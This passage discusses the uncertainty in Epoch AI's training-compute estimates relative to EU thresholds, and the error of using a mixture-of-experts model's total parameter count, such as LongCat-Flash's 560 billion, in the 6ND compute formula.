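The stated uncertainty is much wider than the EU's 30%. The 90% interval spans a factor of three either way for entries labelled "confident", ten for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". For a confident entry of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, the interval runs from 1.3 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25, which includes the EU's upper threshold. The label describes the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure may be more certain than the label suggests.

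Checking an entry with 6ND also requires the number of active parameters. Epoch AI defines its parameter column as the number of learnable parameters, which for an MoE is the total. For LongCat-Flash, the total is 560 billion. Using it in the formula would give 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 21 times too high and well above the EU's upper threshold.
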